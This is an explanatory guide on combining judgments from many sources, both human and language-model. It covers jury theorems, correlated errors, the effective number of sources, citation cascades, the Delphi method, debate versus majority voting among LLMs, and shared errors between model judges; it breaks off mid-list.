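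The vote alone does not reliably show whether the majority is right. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if a large number of independent and equally competent voters split 60 to 40, each voter's chance of being right must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. People who think well of their fellow voters will find a larger majority more persuasive, since it is harder to believe that voters are right only 30% of the time than 49.9% of the time. But Goodin and Estlund also discuss the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which the United States Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. It is hard to believe that senators were either 98% or 2% reliable on such a matter. More probably, nearly all of them relied on President Johnson's false account. The worked example above gives a stronger reason not to trust a large majority. A large pool there splits about 80 to 20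 on ordinary questions and 70 to 30 on misleading ones, so a 70% majority is a sign that the majority is wrong.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use the vote to estimate the voters' competence and the right answer together. If everyone's competence is known and is the same whichever answer is true, only the margin matters, so a 56–44 vote is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of ten. They find this suspicious, because a close vote suggests a hard question. They instead treat every competence between one half and 1 as equally likely at first, then update on the vote. The unanimous ten are then right with probability 0.9995, and the 56–44 majority with probability 0.88. This is a sensible way to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it rules out from the start misleading questions, on which voters are more likely to be wrong than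 right. If competences below one half were just as likely as those above it, even a unanimous vote would leave the two answers equally probable.

Dietrich himself replies that being usually wrong is unstable, because people who notice it can reverse their judgments. This works only if they find out whether their past judgments were right and can recognise the next misleading question. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that nobody needs to know exact competences, because the theorems require only inequalities, such as competence above one half. An inequality is easier to establish than an exact figure, but for a single question it is still in doubt whether competence is above one half.

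Track records are a better answer. Dietrich accepts that people can be competent over a natural class of questions, such as all criminal trials, even when no one can establish their competence in a particular trial. An aggregator can therefore report how often its majority has been right on questions of the same type, though that rate doesn't show whether the current question is an exception.

### Testing the pool by type of question

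To get such a record, a developer needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. The sources must answer them without seeing the solutions. The developer then groups the questions by features known beforehand, such as subject, date or the kind of evidence available, and measures how often the sources are right in each group.

With 140 ordinary questions and 60 misleading ones in the proportions of the worked example, the overall score is 65%. If the misleading questions all depend on before-and-after comparisons that ignore the season, grouping the questions by type of evidence will show a score of only 30% on them, below the 50% expected from coin flips. For those questions, the developer should find a source that uses different evidence or have the system return no majority answer.

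The size of the test should be judged by the number of questions, because sources tend to fail on the same ones. Forty sources answering ten questions give 400 answers, but these may provide little more information about that type of question than ten answers would. With ten questions, the standard error of a score can be as large as 16 percentage points, so a score of 30% might well be bad luck. With 60 questions, it is at most about 6.5 points, and 30% is clearly below chance.

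It also helps to record what share of the pool got each question right. The proportion of questions on which more than half of the pool was right estimates the ceiling for a much larger pool. These shares can also reveal when reversing the majority's answer would still leave many questions wrong. An average score of 30% on a question type, for example, could mean that each source has a 10% chance of being right on three quarters of the questions and a 90% chance on the rest. The majority of a large pool would then be right on about a quarter of the questions, and reversing its answers would make that quarter wrong.

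A test of the sources should score questions whose correct answer is "yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "no". The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* illustrates why, using the example of a claim that global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Such a specific claim is usually false, so people who reject it will usually be right. If 5% of the specific claims in a test are true, a pool that rejects them all scores 95% overall but 0% on the true ones.

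Developers have to fix the question types before they look at the scores. Dietrich notes that you can make anyone look as incompetent as you like by collecting only the questions they got wrong. A developer who searches through enough groupings will find one where the sources score badly by chance, so a type with low scores needs a second test on new questions.

Questions with known answers may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to settle the questions that have good evidence. If so, the sources' accuracy on them will overstate their accuracy on open questions. The best test cases are questions that were open when the sources answered and were settled later, such as how New York's charge would affect traffic speeds, which economists predicted before anyone could measure them.

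## Find out how far the sources depend on one another

A pool of sources can pass every test of competence and still contain much less information than its size suggests, because its members may be wrong in the same cases. For example, twenty analysts who use the same faulty traffic counter will be wrong together. The error correlation, *r*, measures this tendency and ranges from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for sources that always err together.

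### The effective number of sources

Return to the model in which each source reports the truth plus a shared bias plus its own noise. Let the noise have variance *s*² for every source and correlation *r* between every pair. To get the variance of the average of *n* reports, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by *n*². There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so

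variance of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The second term shrinks as the pool grows, but *rs*² stays the same no matter how many sources are added. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same expression for the share of correct answers in a vote, with *p*(1 − *p*) in place of *s*², where *p* is each source's probability of answering correctly.

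An average of *m* independent sources would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of sources = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. Survey statisticians have long used the formula because people in the same household or neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

| Error correlation | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling, 1/*r* |
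|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.4, going from five sources to a hundred adds about half an independent source. Replacing those five with five whose correlation is 0.1 adds about 1.7. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even at 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth only about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Language models that answer separately can come close to the middle row, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the ceiling for one set of model judges at about 2.6 independent votes.

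When the correlation differs from pair to pair, the average over all pairs can be used as *r* if the sources are equally noisy and equally weighted. The formula covers only noise, so any bias shared by the whole pool is additional error.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, apply the formula to repeated answers from one model. The model draws each answer separately, but its answers to a hard question tend to be wrong together. The correlation *r* equals the variance of competence across questions divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the average competence. The earlier pool, which was right 80% of the time on 70% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, has an average competence of 0.65 and a variance of 0.0525. Its *r* is therefore 0.0525 / (0.65 × 0.35) = 0.23, and the ceiling is 4.3 sources. On a set of school mathematics problems,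 Yu and colleagues found that 32 answers were enough to reach 96–98% of the ceiling for each of three models.

The effective number describes how much the result of a vote varies, but it can be a misleading guide to how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a majority's accuracy by assuming that the vote follows a bell curve, with the effective number as the number of independent voters. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's extreme case, competence is 99% on half the questions and 49% on the other half. The correlation is 0.32 and the ceiling on the effective number is 3.1, so the bell curve gives an accuracy of 83% for a very large pool, when the true figure is 50%. Developers can use the effective number to decide whether more sources are worth adding, but they should measure the majority's accuracy on questions with known answers.

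### Why sources share errors

Shared evidence is the hardest cause of dependence to see. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies believed that the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that virtually all the information came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost a hundred reports from him, so an analyst who read fifty of them was still relying on a single source.

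*Combining Overlapping Information*, a management science paper, studies how a decision maker should combine judgments from experts who share some of their information. Suppose two analysts each average ten equally noisy traffic measurements, four of which they share. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the shared fraction, so the average of their two results is as precise as 14.3 independent measurements. Together they have seen sixteen different measurements, but averaging their results loses some of that information because it counts the four shared ones twice. When the measurements themselves are available, pooling them is better than averaging the analysts' conclusions.

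Sources can become dependent by copying a claim from one another, even when there is little or no evidence for it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped all 242 English-language PubMed papers on the claim that the protein beta amyloid builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Later papers cited those that favoured the claim and neglected those with contrary results. Many papers repeated the claim without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), the most authoritative papers included four from a single laboratory, two of which used the same data without citing each other.

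Sources can also copy one another in a circle. *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (Eric Randall, 2014) describes how an American student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" as a joke and added it in 2008 to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers and a university press book used the name, and Wikipedia then cited a newspaper as evidence for it. A retrieval system that found the encyclopedia, the newspapers and the book would have several reputable sources for the name, all of them traceable to the student's edit.

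In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore their own evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they thought it came from. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the balls others had drawn.

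Suppose the first two people both guess "light urn" and the third draws a dark ball. Each light ball doubles the odds of the light urn, so two of them give odds of 4 to 1. The third person's dark ball halves the odds to 2 to 1, so the best guess is still "light urn". The third person would have made that guess with either ball, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position. From then on, nobody's guess shows which ball they drew. Such cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible.

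Suppose everyone reasons this way and goes by their own ball when the odds are even. Starting from even odds, the next two guesses are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Either result starts a cascade, and otherwise the odds return to even. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however many people are in line. If 101 people showed their balls instead, the majority colour would identify the urn more than 99.9% of the time, so the group has information that the tally of guesses leaves out. Greenberg argues that biased citation can start cascades of this kind in science.

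### Count origins instead of pages

An aggregator that works from retrieved documents can remove much of this dependence before it combines anything. It should count the origins of each claim, meaning the measurements, studies, documents or witnesses that first supplied the evidence for it.

1. Write down the exact claim each page makes, including the number, place and period.
2. Follow its links and references back until they reach someone who observed or calculated the result. If the trail returns to a page already visited, look for the earliest version.
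3. Check that the origin supports the claim. *Micropublications*, which proposes a format for linking scientific claims to their evidence, treats a citation as a summary of the document behind it, and the summary may be wrong.
4. Merge pages that have the same origin, and set aside any claim that cannot be traced.
5. Compare the origins for shared data, instruments and methods.

Reference lists don't reveal every case where one source depends on another. Sometimes an author learns about a study from an intermediate paper but cites only the study, so the reader cannot see that the author relied on someone else's reading of it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* presents a method for finding such cases that combines text similarity with overlap in reference lists. The same two signals can help a retrieval system find articles that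 paraphrase the same press release. A match suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since two people describing the same experiment are likely to use similar words.

Suppose a system retrieves twenty articles on whether a city's congestion charge has cut traffic by at least 10%. Fourteen report a fall of 14%, and all fourteen derive from one council press release. Eight paraphrase it, five reprint a news agency's story that used it, and one cites a Wikipedia entry that relies on one of the eight. The other six articles trace back to two other origins.

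| Origin | Articles | Reported fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Council press release | 14 | 14% |
| University study | 4 | 6% |
| Motoring organisation's analysis of navigation data | 2 | 5% |

Averaging the articles gives a fall of 11.5%, and averaging the origins gives 8.3%, so the answer changes from yes to no. The precision changes too. If articles with the same origin are perfect copies and the three origins are independent and equally noisy, the average correlation over all pairs of articles is 0.52. The twenty articles then have an effective number of only 1.9, because fourteen copies of one result outweigh the other two results. Giving each origin equal weight raises the effective number to 3.

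The fifth step may lower the effective number again. If the council and the university both used the city's boundary counters, their errors might have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation over the three pairs is then about 0.17, and the effective number falls to 2.25. The origins also don't have to count equally. A study that compares the city with similar cities deserves more weight than a press release that compares two months.

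Merging sources that share an origin can discard evidence. If a journalist obtains the council's raw counts and recalculates the result, the article adds evidence even though it starts from the same data, because the recalculation could have exposed an error. A useful test is whether the writer did any work that might have led to a different answer. The audit also misses origins that the search never found, such as studies in a language the system did not search.

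### When people see one another's answers

Discussion among people can spread errors as well as evidence. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested a minimal form of discussion, in which people saw estimates but no reasons. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. Participants estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates they saw either nothing, the group's average, or every member's estimate.

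When participants could see one another's answers, their estimates converged, but the groups' collective error did not fall correspondingly. The truth was more often near the edge of the range of estimates or outside it, so an observer who trusted the range would have been misled. The participants also became more confident.

Convergence by itself doesn't make an average less accurate. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 90, 100 and 140, for an average of 110. If each moves halfway to the average, the estimates become 100, 105 and 125, and the average is still 110. But the estimates are now half as far apart, so it is harder to tell that the average may be wrong. The average improves if accurate people move less than others. If the person at 100 stays put while the other two move halfway, the new average is about 108.3.

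*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports this pattern in an online experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Everyone made an estimate and then revised it twice. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others, and all had equal influence. In others, one central person was connected to everyone else. People in the control groups saw no one else's answers. The groups with equal influence became reliably more accurate, because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. Groups with a central person were more likely to get worse, because their average moved towards that person's estimate whether or not it was good. In the example above, if the other two people moved halfway towards someone at 140, the average would rise from 110 to 125.

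The shape of the network doesn't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, because members of the Zurich groups also had equal influence, at least when they all saw the same average. The Zurich experiment had only twelve groups, which makes a modest gain hard to detect. Both results are reasons not to use agreement after discussion as evidence, and Becker and colleagues' result suggests that no single member's answer should be more visible than the rest.

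*Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) models a group whose members learn while their opinions converge. Jurors start out independent and improve with practice, but growing consensus correlates their votes and slows their learning. With the paper's main settings, a jury can end up more accurate than a person learning alone only if it has at least seven members. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the model caps the correlation between votes at 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of jurors. The cap makes the votes of large juries nearly independent by assumption, but in practice a large group that reads the same misleading report can have highly correlated votes.

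Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange evidence with less pressure to conform. The experts first answer separately and give their reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, often asking those with extreme estimates to explain them, and the experts revise their answers in private. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports the median and the remaining spread. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can't defer to a famous colleague and don't lose face by changing their minds.

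Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early use of the Delphi method, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. At first the highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest, but after five questionnaires it was about twice the lowest. No one could check the answer, so the convergence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. Comparisons on questions with known answers are more informative. Rowe and Wright's 2001 review counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate judgments, two in which they did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Because these are counts of studies that used different procedures, they support the method but don't show how large a gain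 to expect. A developer who uses it should keep the first-round answers, because they are the only ones given before the experts influenced one another.

### Debate among language models

Developers have applied the idea of discussion to language models. In a typical debate, several models, or several copies of one, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After one or more rounds, the system takes a vote. Since the system could have taken a vote on the separate first answers, a debate has to do better than that vote to justify the extra computation.

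*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) used mixed groups of three, drawn from three models of unequal ability. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made the comparison fairer by matching the budgets. Three copies debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so it compared each debate with a vote among nine separate answers, using 23 open models. Two studies found cases in which debate won. *MADIAVE* (2025) had models infer unstated product features from shop listings, giving each method ten model calls. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

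| Study | Task and models | Vote without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Average of seven benchmarks, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% (best version) |
| Wynn and colleagues | MMLU, one Llama and two weaker Mistral models | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Wynn and colleagues | MMLU, one each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | MMLU, average of 23 models | 76.8% | 76.5% |
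| Ferreira and colleagues | Common-sense questions, average of 23 models | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| *MADIAVE* | Product features, GPT-4o | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Hard MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 86.0% | 90.0% |

Debate usually beats a single answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, it gained 3 to 7 points over one model wherever there was room to improve, but the vote gained about as much or more, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The reasoning model's gain took 14.6 times as many tokens as a single answer, which was already right 85% of the time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also compared equal budgets and found that debate did slightly better on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

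Choi and colleagues offer a theory of why debate hardly changes the debaters' average accuracy. A model's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, from which it draws its reply. The model then sees five replies from copies of itself and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the replies are right, so the expected share of right balls is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 60%. Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, and the debaters' average accuracy was indeed nearly flat from round to round. But the copies have now seen the same replies, so their errors are more correlated, which usually makes a vote among them less accurate even if each copy is as accurate as before.

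The theory assumes that models count one another's answers and ignore the arguments, which are the reason to hold a debate. Real debates correct some errors. Ferreira and colleagues found more changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Teams of different models overturned 64% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. Even so, the mixed teams scored 88.4% on average, a point below a vote among the same models. Choi and colleagues tried to protect correct answers by having models keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised the average score of their debates to about 76%, still just below a plain vote.

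Technical mistakes can bias such comparisons. Debates were sometimes too long for a model to read in full, and when Ferreira and colleagues corrected this, debate's 1.8-point deficit disappeared. Most of these experiments also use small models, because stronger ones already answer nearly all the benchmark questions correctly. They don't show how much debate would help the strongest current models on problems those models often get wrong.

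Repeated exchanges can also lead a whole group to believe something false. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in 45 claims after hearing another speaker's opinion. The claims included popular myths, such as the three-second memory of goldfish. Over 73,080 measurements, the models' new confidence often did not fall between their original opinion and the one they heard. Some models moved past the opinion they heard or away from it, and some drifted towards belief whatever they heard. Even a drift of 2 percentage points per exchange would take a group from 30% confidence to 90% in thirty rounds.

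Dhayalkar then ran groups of twelve real models for eight rounds and used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident in false claims. The real groups of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished with 73% confidence in false claims, and those of a Llama model finished with 14%. Changing who talked to whom moved the result by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. In Becker and colleagues' human groups, however, the result depended on who talked to whom.

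These models told each other how confident they were, in fixed wordings, and exchanged no arguments, so the experiment resembles the Zurich study more than a debate. Dhayalkar suggests testing a model in pairs before using it in a group, to see how its confidence in known falsehoods drifts. That check would have missed two of the four failures. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model became slightly *less* confident in false claims in the average paired exchange, yet groups of them still ended up believing those claims. A developer should test whole groups over as many rounds as the finished system will run.

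When models debate questions of opinion, the transcript can make them seem to have changed their views more than they did. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet their final choice was the same as their first in over 92% of comparisons. A summary that the models "reached agreement after discussion" might therefore reflect the instructions more than any change of view.

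For factual questions, a sensible default is to collect the answers separately, store them, and take a vote, adding a debate only if it beats that vote on test questions using the same amount of compute. Debate is most likely to help when the participants know different things. Qian cites work by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. Copies of one model that have all read the same twenty pages have no new evidence to give each other, but a developer could give each copy a different original source to examine.

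## Measure shared errors among language models

Developers often pool models from different companies instead of copies of one model. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Developers can check whether they do by testing the models on questions with known answers, as several research groups have done with dozens or hundreds of models.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. It compares every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models' wrong answers would match a third of the time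 if errors were random. They matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

Models can easily agree more often than random errors would predict, because question writers include wrong options that people find tempting, and models learn from people's writing. Some of the 60% therefore comes from the questions. The rate also depended on the pair of models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 7 points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. One reason may be that strong models mostly miss questions with an especially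 tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Company names don't reliably show which models share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed.

These rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, which the error correlation captures. Two models might both fail on only one question in a hundred and still give the same wrong answer every time they do. Shared wrong answers matter most when one model grades another, because the grader will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the grader.

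### Panels and their best members

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. A label counted as right if it matched the human majority. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and 67.5% for the average model.

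To estimate what independent judges would have scored, the study sorted the items into three bands by how much people disagreed about them. It recorded how often each judge gave each label in each band, then simulated votes drawn separately at those rates. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time. That figure shows how misleading the independence formula is, but better judges might not be able to reach it, because the simulation treats items in the same band as equally hard. Differences in difficulty alone can make separate judges fail on the same items. With ten bands instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap instead of 6.8%, and a finer measure might explain more.

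All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

The "right" answer is only weakly defined here, because people disagree about most ChaosNLI items. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had at least 80% agreement among annotators. When people split almost evenly, nine judges who all choose the slightly less popular reading count as sharing an error, even though that reading may not be wrong. But ambiguity does not fully explain the low effective number. It rose only to 2.67 on the 179 clearer items, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key is fixed. Rewording the instructions barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy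 to 69.2%.

Votes did no better in law or medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models on medical questions cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, main set (9 models) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
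| ChaosNLI, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| ChaosNLI, story explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Medical questions (12 models) | 88.0% | 88.3% |

The right-hand column slightly overstates performance, because the researchers chose the best model using the same questions on which they scored it. In the legal test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these errors were due to flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received, and a third had an option that gave one percentage in words and another in figures.

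At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. This is poor evidence for the inference Manrique and colleagues draw from it, that the group "knows" answers that a vote fails to recover, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The figure does give an upper limit on the score of any method that chooses among the models' answers.

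### When every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, builds on that limit. Let *β* be the share of questions on which every model is wrong. On those questions, a vote has only wrong answers to choose from, and so does a router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Neither can exceed an accuracy of 1 − *β*. The best single model is wrong on those questions too, so the largest possible gain over it is its error rate minus *β*. If the best model errs on 8% of questions and all models fail together on 6%, no vote or router can gain more than 2 percentage points. A system that writes a new answer from several drafts can exceed this limit, because it can return an answer that none of the models gave.

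Correlations between pairs of models do not determine *β*. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 5. The error correlation is then 0.06 for each pair, but two quite different pools of models fit these numbers.

| Number of questions | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 55 | 50 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 45 |
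| Exactly two wrong | 15 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Ceiling, 1 − *β* | 100% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 85% | 95% |

Pairwise measurements cannot distinguish pool A from pool B. The ceiling also does not predict how accurate the vote will be. Pool B has the lower ceiling but the more accurate vote, because its shared failures fall on 5 questions, while those in pool A make the vote wrong on 15.

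Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows that, in general, the majority of three models is right with probability 1 − 3*D* + 2*F*, where *D* is the average share of questions that a pair gets wrong together and *F* is the share that all three get wrong. This gives 1 − 0.15 + 0 = 0.85 for pool A and 1 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.95 for pool B.

Chen measured *β* with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router could have gained about 11 points. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. Such predictions are exact by construction for pools of two,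 but they fall further below the observed rate as the pool grows. We would expect this pattern if all the models fail on some problems for a common reason.

The format of the questions strongly affects how many errors all models appear to share. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). Among dozens of models, some will guess the right option, so a multiple-choice test makes the ceiling look higher than it will be for a system that has to produce its own answers. Five model judges graded the free answers, and errors shared by the judges may have affected the count.

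A large possible gain may also be hard to achieve in practice. Chen built four routers for a pool of 15 models on an easier mix of questions, and the most successful captured 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance. One router, a language model, read a description of each candidate's strengths and then sent every question to the best model in the pool.

### Two models and one false claim

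Many systems use a second model to check the first and raise an alarm only if the two disagree. Their blind spot is a false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its size from three numbers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* the correlation between these errors. The covariance of the two errors is the probability that both occur minus *p*₁*p*₂. It also equals *r* times the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for each model. Hence:

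share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model makes all of the better model's errors.

The formula requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that works without one, using pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72."

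1. Ask each model about the two claims separately.
2. Count the pairs for which both models accept both claims. Each model must have accepted the false one, so these are certain shared errors.
3. Divide by the number of pairs to get a minimum for the share of false claims that both models accept.

Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The check finds those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because accepting one claim and rejecting the other looks like a correct answer. The check misses more as models become more consistent, since a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. A low result therefore doesn't prove that shared errors are rare. The researchers tried the check on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After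 they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

They also tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two weaker-than-average models were the only ones from their families, so they could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, the share with the second kind of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

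The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts 15% of false claims reduces shared errors to 8.1%. A developer therefore probably gains nothing by choosing a second model that is more different from the first but five points less accurate.

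Choosing models by a better measure of difference than family may reduce shared errors further. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. Answers with similar structure take up less space together because they share patterns. After adjusting for length and for the characters used, they found that pairs with less shared structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on all ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. Five-model panels selected for dissimilar structure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. They gave only slightly more correct answers, because a panel gives no answer when fewer than three members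 agree. Tieman and Markou compared these panels only with other panels, so their results don't show whether the panels would beat the best single model.

### Voting rules that look beyond the count

When the majority may be wrong, an aggregator can try other signals, such as how strongly the sources agree or how confident they are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement among repeated answers from one model. Fifty-three participants in a computer science course collected 50 answers per question, 265,000 in all. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA-Diamond cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Newer models do far better on these questions, but the result shows a model can be very consistent without being accurate.

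In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) compared five rules for choosing an answer: counting votes, taking the single most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting votes by predicted popularity, and applying the "surprisingly popular" rule. The last rule can in principle find the right answer when most people are wrong.

1. Ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer.
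2. Work out the actual share of votes for each answer.
3. Average the predictions to get the expected share.
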